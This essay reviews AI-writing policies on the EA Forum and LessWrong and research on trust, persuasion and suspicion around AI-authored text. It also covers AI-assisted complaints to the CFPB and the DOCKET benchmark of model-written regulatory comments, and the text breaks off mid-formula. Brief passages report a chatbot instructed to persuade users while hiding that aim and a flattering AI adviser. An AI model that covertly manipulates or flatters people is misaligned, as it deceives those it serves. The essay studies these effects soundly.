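The EA Forum serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI safety. Tremlett and Francis (2026) set out the forum's first rules on AI writing in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* on May 7. They rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind AI text. They also rejected relying on votes alone, because many AI-generated posts seem worth reading but turn out, on a closer look, to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. As a compromise, they required authors to disclose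 AI writing at the top of a post so that readers could decide for themselves.

Some authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added AI disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. These disclosures misled readers about whether a person or a model had written the post.

The over-disclosure resulted partly from the design. Austin, a member, complained that the warning box was scaring people into mentioning even copy-editing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another member, thought that putting the notice at the top implied something was bad about the post, and that writers might give up helpful uses of AI to avoid it. Toby Tremlett, who co-wrote the policy, confirmed that it was partly intended to make AI drafting slightly less appealing.

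On July 3 the moderators stopped requiring disclosure. Pangram, the commercial detector that made very few mistakes on longer texts in independent tests, now scans every post, and the site either leaves the post unlabelled or marks it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on Pangram's exact scores. They set the boundaries leniently and expected some posts with a little AI text to go unlabelled.

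Tremlett and Francis call Pangram "remarkably accurate" based on the moderators' experience with it in the first two months. The moderators used Pangram to decide which posts needed a disclosure, and they had no independent record of who had written what. They could notice when a score differed from their own impression, but that is a weaker check than testing the detector on texts whose authorship is known.

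Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This lets an honest writer catch a mistaken label early, but it also lets someone with an AI-generated post reword it until the label disappears. An author who disputes a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Tremlett and Francis don't specify what evidence would settle a dispute, though earlier drafts would be the obvious evidence to check first.

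The labels also apply to some uses of AI that the same policy recommends. A non-native speaker may let a model redraft a post, and an author may pass an essay back and forth with a model until "it turns out good". Either text could get the label "Mostly AI-written". Comments and short posts get no labels. The policy doesn't explain this exemption, but it is sensible because detectors do worst on short text.

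A detector error harms a writer less on the EA Forum, where the post gets a label, than on LessWrong, where it may not appear at all. But EA Forum moderators also move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page, and they consider fully AI-written text overwhelmingly likely to be one or the other.

### The argument that AI text is not testimony

LessWrong's moderators based their 2026 rule largely on an essay by a member of the site. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues in four steps:

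1. Readers care about the mind that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, AI-generated text has no such mind behind it.
3. AI-generated text therefore can't do what writing normally does between people.
4. People therefore shouldn't share it as though someone had written it.

An obvious objection to the first step is that identical texts give a reader the same thing, however they were written. TsviBT replies that readers do more than take in the words. They have to rely on many claims they can't easily check, so they keep track of who has been right before, and this works only if writers stake some reputation on what they write. Readers also ask follow-up questions, and useful answers have to come from the thinking that led to the text, which someone who posted a model's sentence may not have done.

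The second step is the easiest to dispute, and LessWrong's moderators didn't rely on it. For them it was enough that someone or something other than the named author had produced the words. They compared this with plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the supposed author believes. A member who has to defend a confident claim in such a post might reread it and find that they aren't confident at all. TsviBT makes a similar fallback argument that even if language models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

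TsviBT also doubts that there is ever a good occasion to post AI text. The argument is that people shouldn't post surprising claims they haven't investigated, that they could write something better themselves if they have investigated, and that there is little reason to post text with nothing surprising in it. The second claim is the weak one, because many people who have investigated a subject thoroughly still write slowly or badly.

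### Replies to the argument

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He thought the new rule would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output. He said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog. He suggested instead letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves.

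A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because even members with high karma, the score they earn from other people's votes, were getting it wrong too often. The moderators read far more of these posts than anyone else, so their impression is some evidence. But they were mainly judging the prose, and an author may still agree with a post written in stale prose.

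A better check is to question the author, as TsviBT's own argument suggests. Under Hernandez's post, readers asked her about the EU's AI Act, limits on computer chips and the American ban on assault weapons. She answered at length and conceded that one of her claims had been too broad. She could evidently back up her post with her own thinking, whichever phrases the model had contributed, so by that test it was testimony.

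The moderators also reassured Nanda, telling him that his posts scored 0.0 on their detector and that transcription followed by light editing didn't need a block. This decision was reasonable but didn't follow from the text of the rule, which Nanda asked them to reword.

Dictation and translation are hard cases for the rule but not for the argument behind it. A witness who speaks through an interpreter is still the one testifying, as long as the interpreter adds nothing. The same is true of a writer who uses a model to clean up a transcript or translate an essay faithfully. But models often do add things. David T, commenting on the EA Forum's policy, would rather read a non-native speaker's own thoughts with some grammatical errors than the same thoughts mixed with vaguely similar ideas that aren't theirs. Writing with errors isn't an option for someone who can't write in English at all.

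Dawn Drescher, also on the EA Forum, pointed out that busy researchers already talk through their ideas with junior colleagues, who write them up, and saw no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. On TsviBT's original argument, the two differ because the junior colleague has a mind and understands the subject. LessWrong's weaker version of the argument applies equally to human ghostwriters, whose words aren't the named author's either, yet the site's rule covers only language models. Nick Laing, who wants every post to be its author's "100%", thinks human ghostwriting is wrong too. AI ghostwriting also differs in practice because anyone can have a model write ten forum posts a day, while few people can afford a human ghostwriter for even one.

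Other members wanted to judge text purely on its merits. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Laing had compared AI labels to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Someone replied that people need ingredient lists because they can't see what is in their food, whereas they can see everything in a text. This argument works for a mathematical proof, which is equally good whoever wrote it. It works less well for Hernandez's warning that companies' lawyers would find ways around a vague ban, because most readers have to take her word for how such lawyers work.

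Judging posts on merit also takes time. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, argued that posts need to be reliably true without taking up much of the moderators' attention, and that models make it easy to submit things nobody has checked. Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum member, answered a similar point by saying that readers can quickly skim a bad post and ignore it or vote it down. But skimming won't catch the posts that worried Tremlett and Francis, which look good until someone reads them closely.

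Brad West, another EA Forum member, made the more damaging criticism that rules about wording miss the worst uses of AI. If someone accepts a model's mistaken research and writes it up in their own words, neither forum's rule would require a label. A LessWrong post about solar storms may be an example. Its author had used AI in the research, and the site's moderators had chosen to promote it. A member, Jeffrey Heninger, showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator tentatively accepted that the post contained more errors than it should have, but thought that its main point was still right and that blaming AI was a mistake.

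### What the moderation record leaves out

LessWrong publishes the posts and comments it rejects, usually with a reason. Its *Rejected Content Section* invites anyone to look through them for good work that moderators rejected by mistake, and writers who disagree with a decision can message the team. An outsider could read a hundred posts that LessWrong rejected as AI-written and judge whether they were any good, or whether moderators had treated similar posts alike.

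The outsider still couldn't tell how many of the hundred a model had written. The authors know, but those who used AI have a reason to deny it, and their denials look the same as honest ones. The record also doesn't identify AI text that got through, so the outsider can't use it to work out what share of AI-generated posts the forum catches. A rise in rejections after March 2026 could mean that more people were submitting AI text, or only that the moderators had lowered the threshold for rejection.

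The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of accounts from people who left. Hernandez could defend herself because her post was already up and popular, and Nanda got an answer within the discussion because the moderators knew his work. A newcomer whose first post disappears has no readers to take their side and may go elsewhere. The public complaints therefore come mostly from people who fared fairly well under the rules. They also leave out members who never submit a draft because they expect the software to reject it.

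Neither forum's policy announcement includes the number of appeals or how many succeeded. Those figures would help, but a low number of appeals could mean either that there were few mistakes or that many writers gave up without appealing.

LessWrong could measure its detector's false positive rate by running it at the current threshold on essays posted before ChatGPT was released. Even with a 1% false positive rate, a forum that received 20 human-written posts a day would wrongly reject about 73 a year.

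## How suspicion of AI authorship affects real participants

Suspicion of AI authorship can harm people who wrote their comments themselves. Readers may give a comment less weight if they think a model wrote it, and may distrust every comment in a docket if they know that some are AI-generated. People who fear being accused may write differently or stop taking part. Most experiments on these effects concern jobs, classrooms or news articles rather than policy comments, and people who stay silent are hard to study.

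### Trust in people who admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma*. Participants consistently trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's press release, gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

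Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. It fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

These examples come from work and teaching, and the penalty may be smaller for public comments. Students expect a professor to do the grading, but people don't generally expect a citizen to write to an agency without help. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons behind the drop. They analysed what people wrote when asked about AI use, then ran an experiment with short scenarios. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical and made the person seem less committed and less authentic.

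If people penalize AI use only because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. Doubts about a writer's commitment could last longer. They are also more reasonable in politics, because the effort someone puts into a letter to a senator is some evidence of how much they care.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, found that some ways of disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust and others did not.

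### AI labels on policy messages

An official or voter might trust a writer less and still find the argument convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read one message. Some were led to believe that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

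The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the message was. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the lack of effect.

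Older participants may be an exception, because the AI label reduced the messages' effect on them by about three points compared with the human label. But Gallegos and colleagues tested five characteristics, including party and education, and only age showed such a difference. They also chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a chance to persuade.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a small penalty for content labeled as AI-generated. They showed 3,861 British adults an article, laid out like a BBC news page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). For about half of the participants, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Those participants rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy,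 but their support for it did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues had expected the penalty to grow if they first explained what generative AI was, but the explanation made it smaller.

A more recent experiment suggests that people care more about a persuader's purpose than about whether it is an AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

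The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Readers of a written comment usually don't know when AI wrote it, so the result may not fully apply to them. But it suggests the Southern California air board would have learned more from hearing that a consultant had bought a guaranteed number of emails than from hearing that a model had written them.

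*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for labels on an AI adviser that flattered its users. A basic AI label had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust but had little effect on whether people took the advice.

### Why trust can fall while persuasion doesn't

A reader can trust a writer less for using ChatGPT, perhaps because it seems lazy, and still accept the writer's reasons and conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that relied on evidence and logic, which they think readers find credible regardless of the source. They expect readers to penalize AI-generated messages more when the messages sound more human and personal.

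The experiments also differ in whether readers had a person to blame for using AI. A professor who grades with AI may seem to have neglected part of the job, but the label in the Gallegos experiment credited an "expert AI model", so participants had no human author to consider lazy.

Or the effect on persuasion may be real but too small to detect. Wang and colleagues found that perceived accuracy dropped by about 4% of the scale. If a label also made a message 4% less persuasive, the 9.74-point shift would shrink by about 0.4 points, which Gallegos and colleagues could not have detected with 1,601 people.

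These findings don't show that suspicion is harmless to a policy comment, because the researchers paid people to read a message before asking what they thought of it. An official or forum member who suspects AI can stop reading and miss an argument that might have persuaded them.

### Guessing without a label

Most commenters don't disclose whether they used AI, so readers have to guess. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments on the consequences, with 940 participants in total. Each participant rated four press releases, supposedly by freelance marketers, and said how likely they would be to hire each writer. People had written all the press releases. To make half sound more like AI, the researchers made three sentences in each wordier and replaced common words with rarer ones. "Meet friendly villagers", for example, became "Encounter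 affable villagers".

Participants rated their likelihood of hiring the writer at roughly 70 to 80 out of 100 when they felt sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected AI.

Suspicion probably didn't cause that whole difference. The researchers couldn't randomly assign suspicion, and participants who disliked a press release may have both rated the writer lower and concluded that AI wrote it. Schilke and Reimann's experiments are better evidence on cause because they compared people's reactions with and without a disclosure, and the three drops the university reported were between 16% and 20%. Still, Kadoma and colleagues show how often readers suspect human writers when prompted to look for AI. Participants judged 35% to 42% of the press releases to be AI-generated, depending on the group of writers.

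### When readers know that some comments are fake

Suspicion may do most harm where people expect a mixture of human and AI text, and a public docket contains such a mixture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers presented human-written Airbnb profiles as either human-written or AI-written. Presenting profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing both kinds. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect.

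If an agency labelled the AI-generated comments it caught, readers might put too much trust in those it missed. The same paper describes this as an "implied truth effect", in which a warning on some items makes people more inclined to believe the rest.

The most direct research on rulemaking comes from a team at the University of Oklahoma. Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents interviews with officials at six federal agencies and four online experiments with about 1,300 US citizens. The subject is "opinion spam", which includes mass, computer-generated and fake comments.

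The officials said comments are not votes, and that they mostly ignore spam because it repeats other comments or lacks substance. But they also said political appointees and elected officials want to know the numbers. Some worried that spam takes up staff time, drowns out other groups and makes the process seem less legitimate. The agencies disagreed about how big the problem was.

For the first experiment, the researchers built a copy of regulations.gov and asked people to read about and comment on a fictitious gun rule. Some participants saw duplicated comments. According to Jensen's slides, highly engaged people commented anyway and became more confrontational, while people who were merely aware of the issue, "the vast majority", were discouraged from commenting. That would be worrying, because spam would leave mostly the more confrontational people commenting.

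The published results don't support this. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 149 and 250 participants, that appear to be the first two in the slides. The researchers sorted participants into passive, aware and active groups by whether they saw gun ownership as a problem, felt involved in it and felt able to do something about it. In the first experiment, the passive group scored 2.19 out of 5 for intention to use regulations.gov, the aware group 2.76 and the active group 3.71. Seeing duplicates did not significantly affect this intention in either experiment, or how legitimate people thought the resulting rule would be.

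Duplicates seemed to affect whether people felt that the public and the agency could influence each other, but the effect depended on the group. Active people did not react worst, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The experiments were too small to rule out some discouragement. In the larger one, about 125 people saw duplicates and about 125 did not. Given how widely answers varied, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting a 0.3-point drop, roughly half the gap between passive and aware people. The slides include no effect sizes or explanation of why their conclusion differs, so the published result deserves more weight.

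Neither experiment tested suspicion of AI authorship. The spam consisted of duplicated comments that people had written, and participants could see the repetition. If a model had worded every comment differently, visitors to the docket would probably not have noticed the campaign, or had any reason to feel discouraged, until a newspaper reported it.

Participants may also distrust the staff or AI that read their comments. In the second experiment, Andreu Perez and colleagues told people that agency staff, AI or both would filter the comments, and found no significant overall difference in their attitudes. Jensen's slides report two further experiments, on immigration and transgender rights, in which people trusted agencies most when employees evaluated the comments.

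### Dismissing genuine statements as AI

Once people know that fakes are common, someone who wants to reject a genuine statement can call it fake. Researchers call the benefit to that person the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians.

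Politicians who falsely called a true story about them misinformation gained support among voters of both parties, and did better than those who apologised or said nothing. The claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. It didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media, which is some evidence against the fear that each false claim makes people distrust everything.

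Public comments are nearly all text, the form in which the tactic worked in experiments. A politician who receives 5,000 genuine letters against an AI bill could say that bots wrote them, and most voters would have no way to check. The claim would be easier to believe if a few of the letters were fake. After lawmakers found false sign-ins against Washington's tax on millionaires, for instance, the tax's supporters had an excuse to dismiss genuine opponents too. But the experiments concerned scandals, in which loyal supporters want to believe their politician. People may be less ready to believe that thousands of letters from their neighbours are fake.

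False claims that something is AI-generated sometimes fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a case from Sudan in which a man named Ardol tweeted that an authentic recording was AI-generated. Most of the responses that the researchers analysed rejected the claim. People pointed to inside jokes and local jargon in the recording, which they thought AI couldn't yet imitate. Local detail could also help a genuine commenter answer suspicions of AI authorship, though it becomes weaker evidence as models get better at inventing it.

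### Who gets accused

Kadoma and colleagues tested whether readers suspect some groups more than others, by changing the names and photographs on the freelancers' profiles:

| Supposed writer | Share judged AI-generated | Comparison group | Share judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.2% | Women | 35.3% |
| White men | 40.2% | Black men | 37.2% |
| East Asian men | 42.0% | White American men | 35.1% |

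The difference in suspicion between men and women was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the press releases that the researchers had edited to sound like AI. The difference between Black and white writers could easily be due to chance. East Asian writers attracted more suspicion than white Americans, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. None of the three experiments found that quality ratings or hiring fell more for one group than for another when participants suspected AI.

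The East Asian result is therefore only weak evidence that readers suspect people because they seem foreign. The foreign-seeming freelancers also had the same fluent press releases as everyone else, so the experiment didn't test how readers react to second-language writing. That may be the larger problem, because real second-language writers may use the simpler, more formulaic English that misled older detectors.

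Formal writing attracts suspicion from human readers too. In the experiment on race, wordier sentences and rarer synonyms made participants more likely to suspect AI, whichever group the writer appeared to belong to. Lawyers and civil servants often write this way, so they are easily suspected, as the lawyer Katalina Hernandez found on LessWrong.

Neurodivergent writers, such as autistic people, may also write in ways that readers or software mistake for AI. In 2023 Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, got a zero on an assignment after a detector flagged it as AI-generated, Bloomberg later reported. She explained that she was autistic and wrote in a formulaic way. The university eventually changed the grade, but her teacher warned that another flag would count as plagiarism. One case isn't enough to tell whether autistic writers are accused more often than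 others, or whether the same thing happens in policy debates.

### How writers respond to the risk

Olmsted began recording her screen while she wrote so that she could prove the work was hers. A student can do that for a grade, but someone sending a two-paragraph comment to an agency probably won't. A commenter who did would have nobody to show the recording to, because agencies don't normally tell people that they suspect them of using AI.

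Disclosing AI use doesn't reliably protect writers from accusations. In *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure*, a study by Matthew Vetter and colleagues, students who disclosed their AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it, according to a summary by the University of Economics – Varna. Some of the disclosing students may have used AI more heavily, or disclosed because a teacher already suspected them, so disclosure may not have caused all the accusations. But students who hear about the pattern have a reason to hide their AI use.

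Schilke and Reimann similarly argue that in workplaces, a penalty for disclosing AI use encourages concealment and falls on the people who follow the rules. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers trust in a writer by 20 points and being exposed by somebody else lowers it by 40. Concealment then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%. A writer who used no AI has nothing to disclose, but a false accusation looks the same to readers as a true one, so that writer may also lose 40 points.

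Some people may respond by writing worse on purpose. They may leave in typos, avoid headings or drop a useful summary because it looks like a chatbot's. Hernandez gave up AI editing. These changes matter little to an agency if the argument remains intact, but a comment without headings takes longer to read.

Others may not comment at all. Dylan Plummer, the Sierra Club campaigner, told Planning Magazine that AI comments will make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies adopt in response will discourage people from taking part. This is the opinion of someone who organises public comments, not a measurement. To test it, an agency could invite a random sample of residents to comment, warn half of them that it will scan comments for AI, and compare how many in each half reply. It should also make this comparison separately for people who write in a second language, because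 the overall average could hide a large drop among them.

### When authorship is a fair reason for doubt

Suppose a comment on an AI rule points out that the rule's definition of "high-risk" leaves out two of the systems that the agency gives as examples. Anyone can check this by reading the rule, and its truth doesn't depend on whether a professor or a chatbot noticed it. An accusation of AI authorship therefore gives readers no reason to think the argument is wrong.

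Suspicion of AI authorship can be a sensible reason to check a comment's supporting facts. Language models sometimes invent sources, so an official who suspects AI should look up the studies the comment cites. If they exist and support the claim, the suspicion no longer matters. An official with thousands of comments can't check everything, and may leave the suspicious ones until last. That is defensible if the AI-generated comments in that docket have less substance, but it will mean that some good arguments aren't read properly.

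Personal experience is different because the reader has to rely on the writer. If a nurse writes that an AI tool on her ward failed to flag three patients with sepsis, her comment alone can't confirm it. A model may have invented her, or exaggerated a detail without her noticing. An official who doubts her account should therefore ask her what happened and whether the comment describes it correctly, since learning only whether she used ChatGPT wouldn't establish what happened to the patients.

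For a letter that simply expresses support or opposition, all that matters about the sender is that they exist and agree with it. A constituent who can't write well and has a model draft a letter against a data centre still opposes it, just as a neighbour who writes unaided does. The letter may be weaker evidence of how strongly the constituent feels because it took less effort, but so is a signature on a petition.

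On a forum, an accusation of AI authorship can also replace discussion of a post's argument. If a reader who thinks a post is wrong says only that it sounds like AI, the author has to defend a writing process that nobody else saw instead of answering a specific objection, and the possible mistake goes unexamined.

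## How AI drafting changes who takes part and what they say

Some people who use a language model to write to an agency would otherwise have written badly or not at all. That is the main argument for letting people draft with AI, and it applies especially to notice and comment, where individuals do much worse than organisations.

### Why individuals do badly in notice and comment

In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) contrast individuals with "repeat players", the business lobbies and national advocacy groups that comment on one rule after another. In earlier work on five energy and environmental proposals, they found that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent enormous filings, apparently to get arguments on the record for later lawsuits. Holm and Goodwin work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group,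 but they cite a good deal of academic research with similar findings.

Some of the obstacles to taking part are practical, since few people read the Federal Register and its documents are even harder for someone whose first language isn't English. Individuals are also more likely than organisations to describe what has happened to them or their community, which an agency has less legal reason to answer. Judges generally fault an agency only for ignoring technical arguments and arguments about balancing competing interests, which organisations are good at making.

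Suppose a warehouse worker wants to comment on a proposed rule about software that sets shifts. The software at her job keeps giving her shifts that end after the last bus. A model could find the relevant section of the proposal, explain it in her own language, and turn her complaint into a request that employers let workers enter limits on their hours. The comment would still rest on her experience, but the agency would find it harder to ignore than the complaint alone.

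### More requests, for several reasons

More people are likely to write if drafting becomes easier. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that few people have answered consultations because doing so takes time and expertise, and that people need much less of both with language models. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an older example that didn't involve AI, in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

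Schmitz and his co-authors searched 12 countries for services that were receiving more requests, or more complex ones, and where officials or another reputable source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 qualified, including public comments on German environmental assessments, British local plans and Japan's energy strategy. In 87% of the cases, people used models to produce text with little effort. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith, and a few involved organised campaigns.

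Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their collection can't show that AI caused the increases. Some began before ChatGPT. Officials also notice AI more easily in long letters than in short forms, so they may blame it more often for the letters.

The most striking figure is a reported fivefold rise in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that passes complaints on to banks, lenders and credit bureaus. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, credits the finding to Schmitz and says that people who finally had the tools to file drove the rise, not fraud. Chen gives no starting year. The bureau's own totals, in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), make a fivefold rise since about 2022 plausible, but they also show that the growth began earlier:

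| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints nearly tripled in the two years to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They grew most slowly between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first year. AI may have contributed to the later doubling, when more people were using it, but something else was clearly also increasing complaints.

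The CFPB mostly blames the rise in complaints on credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries on their credit reports, and on social media personalities who give credit advice. It mentions language models and AI agents only as a further complication. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or other consumer reports. One person can complain about up to four companies in one session on the bureau's website, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people complained. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* names a scam that spread on TikTok as another likely cause.

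The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, instead sees the rise in complaints as a sign of growing frustration with financial companies. Both explanations could be true. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, could not verify the bureau's concerns about the submissions, and that the bureau declined to answer its routine questions about the data. According to the GAO, the bureau sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about a third higher than the 2025 total, much slower growth than in the two previous years.

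### Who used AI to complain, and whether it helped

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI detector on 1,134,512 complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. The share of AI-written complaints was close to zero before ChatGPT's release and reached 9.8% by the end of the period.

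If the share had stayed at about 10% for the rest of 2024, about 320,000 complaints would have been AI-written. Total complaints rose by 1.5 million that year, so AI would account for at most about a fifth of the rise, even if nobody would have sent those complaints without it. The strict cut-off probably missed some AI text, and the share may have kept growing. Outsiders can't check this on the newest complaints, because the bureau announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing complaint text.

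Early AI use was highest in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. This probably reflects a real difference in AI use. Older detectors mistook second-language English for AI writing, but this one flagged very few complaints from before ChatGPT, when many second-language writers were already submitting them. The data are by postcode, so they can't show that the second-language speakers in those areas were the ones using AI.

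Companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of complaints flagged as AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human-written. People who use AI may differ from other complainants in ways that also affect the outcome. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues estimated AI's own effect using each postcode's internet access and share of people speaking another language at home, both of which predict AI use. They estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), assuming these features affect a company's decision only by making AI use more likely.

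That is a strong condition. Shin and colleagues offer some support for it by showing that neither feature significantly predicted relief before ChatGPT, but credit repair firms could have begun targeting the same areas at about the same time. Their three experiments, with 1,010 people in total, avoid this problem. Participants acted as complaint handlers and read complaints with the same facts but different wording. Clearer, more professional wording made relief more likely.

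Better wording may help a commenter less than a complainant. A company can give relief to everyone who complains well, but an agency's staff have limited time, so if polished comments get more of their attention, people who write without help may get less. Commenters also have much less to gain personally, since a comment on an AI rule will rarely change the writer's own life, while a complaint can clear a debt from someone's credit report. Schmitz and colleagues expect the largest surges where a successful request is worth money, so the growth at the CFPB probably doesn't predict growth in AI dockets well.

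Models can also change what people write. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines complaints in US federal civil cases by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median citation density of 6.01, compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones from the same period. Among those on standard forms, the flagged complaints had fewer citations. More citations make a filing look more like a lawyer's, but they help only if they are correct. *Generative complaints* describes how the UK's Information Commissioner's Office rebuked someone whose request for a review contained inaccurate statements. The Office suggested that the person had relied on AI.

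### How DOCKET matched comments to rules

When people give a model few points of their own, most of the points in the draft come from the model, so it matters what models write about proposed rules without guidance. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale.

The researchers collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Nearly three quarters of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission. The researchers then used a language model to split each rule into provisions, or single requirements such as "employers should report". They grouped near-identical comments and used a model to extract 13.6 million separate claims from the groups.

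Comparing every claim with every provision would have been too slow, so a quick program first found the passages closest in meaning. A second program, trained on 48,000 labelled pairs, scored them, and GPT-5-mini made the final decision on every pair that scored above a low threshold. The same process linked agencies' responses to comments.

Spangher and colleagues tested the process on the 2017 net neutrality docket, where the commission had cited many comments by number. They recovered 88% of about 1,200 links that an earlier researcher had found. Results were worse at other agencies. The second program did very badly on the Food and Drug Administration's data, though there were only a few correct pairs to test it on. Only 43% of comments to NIST, which ran the request on AI agents, yielded usable text, the lowest share of any agency.

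The collection supports Holm and Goodwin's account of which groups make which arguments. Industry commenters argued mainly about costs (63%), law firms about legal questions (67%), and unions most often about safety (39%). Individuals' concerns varied the most, but nearly one in ten of their comments had technical content, such as a discussion of a particular provision, so individuals can make technical arguments too. Agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording in the final rule, so wording suggested by a drafting tool could become part of a regulation.

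### What models say when they comment alone

For the benchmark, the researchers chose 558 dockets and asked five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and two of Meta's Llama models) how each proposed rule should change. They then compared the answers with 43,371 claims from real commenters.

When models had no extra help, 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched one made by a person in the same docket. The models' style and ways of framing an argument matched far more often, 65% to 82% of the time. An official could easily mistake a model's comment for a typical public comment, though most of its points would not appear in any comment from the public.

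The 18–30% figure sounds worse than it is. A person's comment would also include some points that nobody else had made, so the fair comparison is with another person's comment and not with 100%. A point that every human missed might also be the most useful one in the docket. The kinds of claim that models make are more worrying:

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
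| Opposing the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Arguing about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguing about what is right or fair | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Drawing on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The result in the last row is expected, because a model has no experience of warehouse shifts or sick patients to describe. The shortage of outright opposition is a more serious distortion, because an agency that read mostly model-written comments might think a rule needed only small changes when many people wanted to stop it.

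Spangher and colleagues also measured whose side the models took. They looked at pairs in which a model and a person had made a point about the same thing, and calculated

agreement = same position / (same position + opposing position)

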